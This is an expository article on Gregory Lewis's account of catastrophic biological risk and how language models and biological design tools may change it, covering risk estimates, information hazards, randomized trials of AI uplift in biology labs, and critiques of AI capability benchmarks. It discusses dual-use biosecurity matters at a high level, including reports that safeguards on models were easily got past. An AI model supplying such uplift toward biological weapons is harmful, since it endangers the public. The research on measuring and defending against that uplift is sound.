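# Gregory Lewis on how AI may change catastrophic biological risk

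## What Lewis means by a catastrophic biological risk

A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the danger of a biological event, such as a pandemic, severe enough to threaten humanity's long-term future. The term dates from about 2017. Gregory Lewis, a physician and biosecurity researcher, wrote a long introduction to the subject in 2020, before most people in the field considered AI part of it. The debate now includes two kinds of AI system. Language models, such as Claude or ChatGPT, are trained on text and can answer questions and carry out tasks. Biological design tools are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genes or organisms. Either might change who can cause a biological catastrophe or how bad one could be, and Lewis's account is useful for separating those possibilities.

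Lewis took his medical degree and a master's in public health at Cambridge, worked as a junior doctor and in public health medicine, and last treated patients around 2015. He joined Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a centre for research on large-scale risks, in October 2017, according to The Org's short career summary, *Gregory Lewis*. By April 2020 he was acting head of its biosecurity research group and was studying for a doctorate in mathematical biology, according to the podcast interview *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He has also worked as a forecaster for the company Good Judgment. In *General capability*, written in August 2026, Lewis (2026) argues that no good scale for AI capability exists. No record shows that he worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving,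 although one of its grants partly supported him in 2020. The Org lists no post there, and his name is not on the current team list in Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*.

### The definition and the 10% marker

Lewis's 2020 account is *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, a report he wrote for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact. He writes as a longtermist, someone who thinks that how humanity's whole future goes has profound moral importance. He defines a global catastrophic risk as one that threatens great damage to human welfare worldwide and also endangers the long-term course of humankind. A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is any such risk that is broadly biological.

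Many diseases meet the first condition, but Lewis thinks very few events could meet the second. As a rough indicator, he suggests the death of 10% of the world's people, or about 780 million in 2020. He calls this guesswork. It seems to rest mainly on history, since the deadliest disasters on record killed at most about 10% of the world's people, and humanity kept going through all of them.

Antimicrobial resistance shows how much the second condition excludes. Lewis cites an attempt to model the worst case, in which resistant infections kill 100 million people over 35 years and cut global economic output by 2% to 3.5%. He thinks this scenario is too pessimistic, and he would not count it as a GCBR even if it came true, because humanity had no antibiotics for most of its history. Some specialists would object. Saskia Popescu, whom he cites, has argued that widespread resistance could make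 an influenza pandemic much worse, since many influenza deaths come from bacterial infections that follow the virus.

COVID-19 also falls short of a catastrophic biological risk. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Lewis said that it was a global catastrophe in any ordinary sense but did not threaten human civilisation. The later death toll, which Coefficient Giving puts at tens of millions of excess deaths over five years, supports his judgement by his own measure. The 1918 influenza reached almost the whole globe and killed 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5% to 5% of the world's population. It probably killed more people than either World War, yet it had surprisingly little effect on history.

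By Lewis's estimate, the Black Death killed 20 to 75 million people, around 10% of humanity, which would qualify it as a GCBR on the death toll alone. He nevertheless calls it a near-GCBR because it left another large part of humanity, in the Americas, untouched. The epidemics that followed European colonists across the Atlantic also fall short. They contributed to a fall of about 80% in Mexico's native population over the sixteenth century and crippled whole civilisations, but had little effect on the size of the world's population. Lewis treats these cases as a partial proof of principle, since biological events have caused very high mortality and helped to destroy societies, and he knows of no law of nature that stops a single event from doing both everywhere. The 10% figure marks roughly where he starts to worry about civilisation, but does not settle whether an event is a GCBR.

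Historical death tolls are uncertain enough that whether an event meets the threshold can depend on which estimate is used. Lewis puts the sixth-century plague of Justinian at about 6 million deaths, or 3% of the world's population. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give 25 million and more than 10%. Lewis deliberately chose low estimates because he suspects that academic incentives push historical death tolls upwards. He also mentions archaeological work that casts doubt on whether this plague was a major disaster at all.

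Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely define a global catastrophe as 100 million deaths, about an eighth of Lewis's figure. In the other direction, 80,000 Hours' shorter guide, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, points out that past societies recovered from pandemics that killed up to half their people, and its concern about extinction starts above that level. Lewis concedes that his threshold is highly controversial and that much of what follows depends on it. A lower threshold would shift attention back towards conventional public health.

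It is also uncertain whether a collapse would be permanent. Lewis considers an event that kills 99% of humanity. It would leave about 78 million survivors, far more people than lived in prehistory, with much better knowledge and technology and hundreds of millions of years to rebuild. If recovery is likely, only extinction or something close to it should concern a longtermist very much. But Lewis suggests that recovery may depend on luck, that one catastrophe may lead to others, and that the next civilisation may be worse than ours at handling later dangers. He leaves the question open. The answer affects how GCBRs rank against other problems, because he thinks most of the total risk comes from events that would stop short of extinction.

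### The argument from nature to design

Lewis first claims that natural pandemics are a small and probably shrinking part of the danger. Diseases have rarely driven species extinct, and anatomically modern humans have survived for some 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 10% in each century, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in 10<sup>91</sup>; at 0.001% a century, it would be about 98%. Humanity's long survival is therefore strong evidence against a high natural extinction risk.

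The historical record is much weaker evidence about present risk, because the modern world differs from the one in which the record accumulated. People are healthier and have better sanitation, vaccines and medicines, but they also live more densely, travel by air and keep enormous numbers of animals. Lewis mentions one modelling exercise in which the 1918 influenza, if it struck today, would kill a similar number of people but a much smaller share of the population, because each patient's risk of death would be 90% lower. The effect of air travel is debatable, since frequent mixing may spread milder strains early and so build immunity. Lewis concludes that natural risk has fallen, but he calls this highly uncertain, and reasonable people disagree about whether it has risen or fallen.

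His next premise is that biotechnology puts the worst pathogens of the past within reach of more people. Scientists have already made polio virus, the 1918 influenza strain and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. As such work gets easier, reckless or malicious people may become able to do it too, and more than once. Lewis adds a qualification that is important for later arguments about AI, which is that formidable practical obstacles remain even when something is known to be possible in principle. These obstacles hindered many biological weapons programmes, including some run by states. He expects advances in biotechnology to lower them somewhat, but less than the scientific obstacles.

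The third premise is about design. Evolution favours organisms that reproduce, and killing as many hosts as possible is often a poor way to do that. A person who wanted to cause harm would not have this constraint, and Lewis writes that "Nature may not prove a peerless bioterrorist". Existing life is also only a tiny part of what biology could in principle produce. Engineers have already made enzymes that catalyse reactions unknown in nature, and Lewis thinks it optimistic to assume that the unexplored part contains only familiar dangers.

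His most direct evidence is a set of controversial influenza experiments in which scientists made bird flu transmissible between mammals. In a footnote, he qualifies this evidence by noting that the resulting strains spread rather poorly and were less harmful than the originals. Millett and Snyder-Beattie likewise find that no existing disease combines the worst levels of transmissibility, lethality, resistance to countermeasures and global reach, although each of those levels occurs in some disease.

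Both premises about biotechnology face a larger difficulty, which Lewis stated most plainly in the podcast. Laboratory accidents and bioterrorism have so far killed far fewer people than ordinary infectious disease kills in any year. Expecting much worse means trusting first-principles reasoning over the track record, a kind of argument he has criticised in other settings. He gives this as the main reason many experts in neighbouring fields remain unpersuaded. He replies that the reassuring record for natural disease covers 2,000 centuries, while the record for modern biotechnology covers roughly one.

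### What the numbers rest on

Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk gave estimates for events before 2100. Lewis reports the medians:

| Largest single pandemic before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Natural | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

The respondents thought a natural pandemic was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill a million people, but one-fortieth as likely to cause extinction. That pattern fits Lewis's argument. The figures are weak, and he says to weigh them lightly, because the survey was informal, it didn't correct for who chose to answer, and nobody had tested the respondents' skill at estimating probabilities. His own estimate for natural pandemics is also lower. In the middle column, which is closest to his threshold for a GCBR, the respondents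 gave a natural pandemic a 5% chance, while he puts natural GCBRs below 1% this century. He guesses around 1% or more for GCBRs that people cause.

He also reproduces a set of calculations by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who were close colleagues; both had written a paper with him by 2019, and Coefficient Giving's *Andrew Snyder-Beattie*, a staff page, shows that Snyder-Beattie was research director at FHI and now leads the funder's biosecurity programme. One calculation puts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism at 0.014% a century. It uses a power law, a pattern in which every tenfold increase in the size of an event makes it rarer by the same factor. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism had found a factor of about three, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.5. The chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is then *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>, and the rest is multiplication:

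- The chance that one attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5,000,000,000)<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 0.000014.
- With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that so deadly an attack ends in extinction, the annual risk is 0.0000014.
- Over 100 years that comes to 0.00014, or 0.014%.

Lewis's summary table leaves out the attack rate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie take it from a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Other counts of biological crime and terrorism range from 0.35 to 3.5 a year, which would put the result between 0.005% and 0.05%. Neither they nor Lewis mentions that the formula assumes every attack kills at least one person, although only one of the 42 incidents, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed anyone. Counting only fatal attacks would make the result about forty times smaller.

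Lewis distrusts the model for a more basic reason, which is that it extends a curve from events like the anthrax letters, which killed five people, to events that kill five billion. A power law gives even very extreme events a noticeable probability, but Lewis sees no assurance that the same law holds at that scale. Other factors may dominate there, and the true curve may fall faster or slower. He suspects that the estimates are if anything too low, because they rest on cautious assumptions and ignore trends that he thinks raise the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie similarly say that models built on past attacks cannot capture technology that spreads the ability to make advanced weapons. The 0.014% figure therefore makes no allowance for AI or any other change since the attacks in the data.

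### States, terrorists and individuals

Lewis tentatively thinks deliberate misuse is a greater danger than accident. Well-meaning scientists far outnumber malicious ones and will make more mistakes. But very few of the things that can go wrong would cause a vast disaster, and someone looking for one that would is more likely to find it. He compares this to driving, where accidents kill far more people in total, but an attack on a crowd usually kills more people than a crash does.

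Lewis uses sophistication, a rough measure of resources and understanding, to sort the actors who might cause a biological catastrophe on purpose. States are few, but each can be very dangerous. The Soviet programme Biopreparat, which violated the treaty banning biological weapons, spent billions and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Why a state would want such weapons is less clear, because a secret weapon can't deter anyone, though some writers describe them as a poor country's nuclear deterrent. Lewis responded in the podcast that states do not always act rationally, and that a secret programme may do things its government never authorised.

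Terrorist groups have tried to develop biological weapons and mostly failed. Lewis names al-Qaeda, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and probably ISIS, and attributes their poor results to practical barriers. Lone individuals are the most numerous potential misusers but also the least capable.

Lewis then describes the order in which these groups gain a dangerous capability. At first, only the most sophisticated actors can use it. It becomes easier to acquire over time, until almost anyone who wants it can have it, unless defences have removed the danger first. Most of the risk should therefore come from states and other sophisticated actors at the start, then shift towards weaker and more numerous ones. He assumes that there is a limited stock of such dangers and that each is eventually dealt with. He calls these assumptions very dubious, but defends them partly on the ground that if they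 are false, disaster is inevitable and people can only delay it.

Lewis does not include AI in this sequence, and he does not name it as a cause of biological risk in either the report or the podcast's discussion of GCBRs. The report treats AI as a separate and probably larger risk that competes with biology for talented people, and as a field with similar problems of governance. He links the two causally only in a footnote, where he says that a recent biological catastrophe would probably make humanity worse at handling the development of AI.

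The model can still accommodate it, though what follows is an inference and not Lewis's. A language model that supplied missing expertise would lower the barrier to entry, so terrorists and individuals would become threats sooner. A state with thousands of trained scientists has less need of that help. It might gain more from a biological design tool, which is relevant to his third premise, that pathogens could be worse than any that evolution has produced.

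## Dangerous information and help from AI models

Whether language models would make terrorists and individuals a threat sooner depends on how much a lack of knowledge holds them back and how much of that knowledge a model can supply. Lewis had already worked on an older form of this problem, the question of what biologists should publish.

### What makes information hazardous

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. They argue that biosecurity rules focus on materials, such as samples of dangerous pathogens, although knowledge is increasingly the greater worry. Knowledge is also harder to control, because much of it has both good and bad uses and builds on work that is already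 public.

Both openness and secrecy can do harm. In 2001, Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations published a paper on an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Critics feared that someone could alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way, and thought the paper should not have been published. Others thought publishing it was useful because it drew attention to the danger of relying on a vaccine alone and prompted work on drugs.

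In 2013, two papers described a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins reportedly did not neutralise. The researchers withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which also made it harder for other laboratories to work on a treatment. This caution delayed the discovery that the toxin was less dangerous than it seemed, which came only when other laboratories eventually received samples and their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

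The main test Lewis and colleagues propose for highly hazardous information is whether it gives someone a significant capacity for harm "over what is already widely available". They liken a dangerous project to a puzzle with several missing pieces. The hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish, and it may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Information is also more hazardous when it can substitute for another resource that a malicious person lacks.

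The risk of publishing a fact also depends on who is likely to misuse it. A few sophisticated misusers would probably discover an easy fact for themselves, so publishing it adds little risk. But if there are many unsophisticated ones, most of them might never discover it without help. Lewis and his co-authors had scientific papers in mind. Extending their point to language models is an inference, but it suggests that even help with fairly easy matters could be dangerous if enough people wanted to misuse it.

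### The unilateralist's curse

Hazardous information can get out even when nearly everyone who holds it would keep it back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that several groups could each publish a result, that publication would do more harm than good, and that each group follows its own honest judgement, without selfishness or bias. If each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging publication to be safe, the chance that all *N* groups hold back is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. For ten groups that each have a 10% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

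The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same bad advice, they would err together, and the chance of at least one mistake would stay at 10%. More groups make the problem worse. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, used the example of one scientist in 100 who pursues research that should be left alone. If each of the 100 has a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 63%.

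Lewis wrote about a team led by the virologist David Evans, which had made horsepox virus from scratch. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but the work raised fears about smallpox. Two leading journals rejected the team's paper before a third published it in January 2018, according to another article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). This looks like an example of the unilateralist's curse, because one journal could publish the paper even though two others had rejected it, though journals also reject papers for reasons other than security.

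Horsepox was a case of the curse only if going ahead was a mistake. *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus*, which Lewis's co-author Gigi Gronvall helped to write, describes the experiment as demonstrating abilities that people already assumed scientists had. It also says that the work was not technically trivial. On that view, the horsepox paper added little to what was already available. Lewis and colleagues still mention horsepox among the cases suggesting that present arrangements sometimes fail.

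Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share their reasoning before acting. If they can't, each person should require stronger evidence when more people could act alone. In one worked example, the estimated benefit should exceed 0.54 standard deviations if two people could act, and one standard deviation if four could. Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem, because one mistaken pessimist can then stop something useful.

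### What uplift means

A language model, like a scientific paper, should be judged by what it adds to what people already have. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as internet search. The clearest way to measure it is to assign people at random to work with or without a model and compare their results. If 10 people in 100 finish a task with the internet alone and 20 in 100 finish it with the internet and a model, the uplift is twofold, or ten percentage points. A rise from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100 is also twofold but only one percentage point, so a ratio is hard to interpret without the success rates.

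*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents different uses of the term "uplift". A paper from RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute restricts it to harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, rather than for changes in what people can do.

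A model's score on a biology test doesn't measure uplift, because nobody is using the model to do anything. A model that repeats what a quick search would have found gives access to information but no uplift. The chance of an attack depends on uplift, but also on whether anyone wants to carry one out, can get the materials and succeeds at every other step. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future laboratory trial found fivefold uplift.

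A model mostly adds to published text by finding the relevant material, explaining it at the reader's level and suggesting why an attempt failed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory information, and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck. A model does not supply materials, and it can describe a manual skill but not practise it for anyone. It probably doesn't create the wish to cause harm, although someone who had dismissed an attack as too difficult might reconsider.

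Lewis has made no known public statement since 2023 on whether language models provide such uplift. The acknowledgements of *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, include thanks to a Greg Lewis, presumably him, for in-depth comments, but not his opinion of the paper.

### Trials on paper and in the laboratory

Anthropic has compared people with and without a language model in two studies, one of written planning and one of work in a small laboratory study. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison for biology problems that people solve at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest laboratory trial, run by the research organisation Active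 Site. In all four studies the comparison group could use the internet.

| Trial | Design | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 people, basic laboratory work | A version of Claude | No evidence of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Claude 4 models, including Opus 4 | Much higher scores and fewer critical failures with a model |
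| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, eight sets of computer-based problems | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks of laboratory tasks | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in August 2025 | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

The models clearly helped with written work. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants used a version of Claude without its safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic notes that a similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference, and that models had since become much better. It also calls such trials imperfect proxies, because they leave out practical skill, access to materials and persistence.

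In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison may favour the novices, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models. More surprisingly, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were failing to get, or to recognise, some of the help the models could give.

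Hong and colleagues tested whether the help carries over to a laboratory. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants attempted tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. The judges did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

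The main measure was whether a participant finished all three core tasks. Four people with models and five without them did. This gives no sign of uplift, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

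Partial results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance and well above the 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

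The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the trial, and the range includes both no effect and a lower chance of success. Still, its upper end makes a very large average benefit from these models unlikely for novices.

How much newer models would help depends partly on why the benefit was so small. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the conversations and laboratory notebooks from one of the core tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

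Many of the 56, however, had requested right and wrong materials together. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 used the right materials and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). Much of the failure came earlier, in choices people make at a computer, where the models often gave bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. That is a good reason to expect more uplift from them, but some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the hands-on stage anyway.

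No comparable laboratory trial with late-2026 models appears to have been published. Rodriguez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, discuss such trials as future work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the mid-2025 results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's biology tests of its GPT-6.2 model, which include predicting the outcomes of unpublished experiments and carrying out simulated laboratory work. These tests measure what the model can do alone, which may be considerable, but they do not measure uplift.

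### What experts expect

Forecasters have tried to estimate how such abilities would change the risk of an epidemic. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers in 2025 asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* specifies that the estimates were for 2028.

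The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or about one every 333 years. If models gained several specified abilities, the estimate rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also adopted safeguards and governments required screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

One of the stated abilities was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers then found that models had already done so, although the median respondent had not expected it until after 2030. This doesn't mean the risk is now 1.5%, because the test covered only one of several abilities and its scores don't measure uplift.

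The experts also had no results from the Active Site trial. When the Forecasting Research Institute later showed those results to forecasters, most of them lowered their estimates for 2028 slightly. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. So forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would pass tests and overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory.

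The lower figure of 0.4% depends on safeguards that work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the safeguards on mid-2025 models. None of these figures estimates the risk of a GCBR. The toll of an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be less than a thousandth of the 780 million deaths in Lewis's rough marker.

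### Is information the obstacle?

According to one long-standing view, biological weapons are hard to develop because the practical work is hard, so better instructions would change little. The failures of al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, which Lewis attributes to practical barriers, are consistent with this view. Lewis and colleagues also say that tacit knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse because scientists rarely publish it.

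Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and routine procedures in weeks or months, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

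The Active Site trial offers some support to both sides. More than half the novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a teacher. But only 9 of the 153 participants finished all three core tasks, even though they had eight weeks in a laboratory with the necessary equipment and materials. The number of biology graduates is weak evidence about people working alone, since students have teachers and colleagues to correct them.

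Information and practical skill also overlap. A model that can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest a cause provides some of the help an experienced colleague would. In the trial, 60% of the model group uploaded images. But those who uploaded more were not noticeably better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which may mean that watching someone do the work teaches more than reading a description of it.

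*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with some training may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. It adds that specialists in the relevant field are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic competence. Anthropic has reported that biologists with PhDs did better on written tasks when they used Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

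There is little laboratory evidence on whether training in biology increases the benefit people get from AI models. Prior experience in biology made no clear difference to how much models helped in the Active Site trial, but 84% of the participants were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about trained people. If training does increase the benefit, graduates and technicians may be the first people whom models make dangerous. They are far fewer than the general public, but they start with many of the practical skills that novices lack.

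## Lewis on measuring AI progress and on AI risk

Much of the evidence about newer models comes from test scores, because laboratory trials with people are slow and rare. A higher score usually means a better model, but it is harder to say how much better. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, which he wrote as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, Lewis argues that nobody can yet answer that question for AI in general. The risk he discusses is cybersecurity. He gives no biological example, though a reader raised bioterrorism in the comments.

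### From a score to an ability

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, one unit is also the same amount everywhere. Going from 10°C to 20°C is the same rise as going from 20°C to 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale, such as kelvins or seconds, also has a true zero, so one value can be twice another. The claim that AI is improving twice as fast as before requires an interval scale, and the claim that one model is ten times better than another requires a ratio scale.

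A benchmark score has exact units, but people seldom care about the score itself. Lewis describes two steps, one from the score to whatever the test measured, and another from that to the ability people care about. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but nobody would call the pupil 50% better. The score is a rough guide to how well the pupil answers such questions, and answering them is only part of being good at maths. A higher score can indicate greater ability even if the connection at each step is loose, but the scores indicate how much greater only if both connections are extremely close.

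Measurements are sometimes proportional to the ability being assessed. Someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Footballers' running speed can also be measured exactly, and faster players are better, all else being equal, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to speed.

The same gain in score can also matter more at some levels of performance than at others. An autopilot may be useless until it is right in all but a tiny fraction of cases, so almost all its value comes from the last fraction of a percent. A system that makes scientific breakthroughs might transform the world even with a very low success rate, and improving that rate would matter much less.

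### How the Epoch Capabilities Index sets its units

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from item response theory, which modern IQ tests also use. It estimates how able the test-takers are and how hard the tests are at the same time, from this formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

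The score is a model's result on one benchmark, from 0 to 1. *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch observes only the scores and looks for the values of *C*, *D* and α that fit them best.

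On a benchmark with α = 1, a model two units above the difficulty level scores σ(2), or 88%. A model one unit below it scores σ(−1), or 27%, and a model exactly level with it scores 50%. Models that score 88% and 27% are therefore three units apart, while models that score 27% and 50% are one unit apart. These distances come from the assumed curve. A straight line would give different ones, here scaled so that the step from 27% to 50% is still one unit:

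| Difference in score | Distance with the logistic curve | Distance with a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 27% to 88% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 88% to 95% | 0.95 | 0.3 |

Epoch's researchers found that a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at both ends explained almost the same share of the variation in scores (86.4% and 86.8%), so the data do little to show which curve is right. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters only for fine comparisons, such as the gap between two successive versions of a model. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order, so its overall pattern would be much the same with another curve.

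### How new tests can look like faster progress

Lewis worries more that the benchmarks change along with the models. Researchers design benchmarks to separate the leading models of the day, since a test that all of them pass or all of them fail is of little use. If a benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability, α is high and a small improvement produces a large jump in score. With α = 1, a rise from 27% to 73% represents two units of capability, but with α = 2 it represents only one. If each new benchmark were narrower than the last, scores could climb quickly while ability barely improved. Increasingly broad benchmarks could hide a real acceleration.

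The ECI estimates α separately for each benchmark, so in principle it corrects for this. The correction works only if every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores can rank models but can't measure how far apart they are.

The ECI began to rise faster in 2024, about when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Researchers were also releasing many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where such models should do best. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have α values about 1.5 times as high as older ones. He suggests that the new benchmarks may explain some of the acceleration, but calls the evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if the new benchmarks really separated models more sharply and the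 ECI corrected for this properly.

A commenter named Charlie questioned how Lewis could call the choice of curve a minor issue when he had also said that the correction for changing benchmarks depends entirely on the curve. Charlie suggested refitting the index with several common curves to see whether the speed-up still appeared.

Lewis replied that he had two assumptions in mind, that the curve is logistic and that every benchmark shares the same curve. He thought that replacing the logistic curve with another on all the benchmarks would change little, but he finds it much harder to believe that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all share one curve. He guessed that the speed-up would still appear with a different curve, and that it would shrink only mildly if Epoch used only benchmarks older than the models they score. He would not take passing either test as proof that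 the speed-up is real, but he would take failing one as much stronger evidence against it.

Lewis's caution about a positive result is reasonable, since he already expects one. But a positive result must count at least slightly in favour of the speed-up if a negative one would count against it. Lewis also proposed using simulated data to find out how much the benchmarks' curves would have to differ to produce such a speed-up by themselves. That test would address his main worry more directly. If the differences had to be much larger than those in the real data, changing benchmarks would be a poor explanation for the speed-up.

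### Hours as a unit of ability

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with more familiar units. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR also publishes an 80% horizon from the same curve. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as more useful for deciding how much work to give a model without review.

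Lewis objects to treating time horizons as a linear measure of AI ability. Time has a true zero, and time horizons have grown exponentially. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, the 426-minute increase between them would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

Lewis concedes that this may be unfair. Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, estimates of horizons this long are very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the increase is only 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But any exponential curve has this oddity. Something that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before.

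Lewis suggests that the exponential trend may describe people more than AI, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. He can recall a multiplication table much faster than a child can work it out, but he might need weeks with a textbook for a question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly. Few people would say these differences in time match the differences in ability. If ability instead follows the logarithm of the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is about 1.3 doublings, and the steep time-horizon graph shows roughly the same progress as the much straighter ECI graph, in different units.

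Lewis also found that, oddly, Opus 4.6's time horizon would fall by about 25% if it had passed every short task it failed, because METR's fitted curve would become steeper and reach 50% success at a shorter task length. He attributes this to METR's combining a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that separate models more sharply. Combining them could also make steady progress seem to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks. If so, the time horizons and the ECI may both show an acceleration in 2024 because they share a flaw, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

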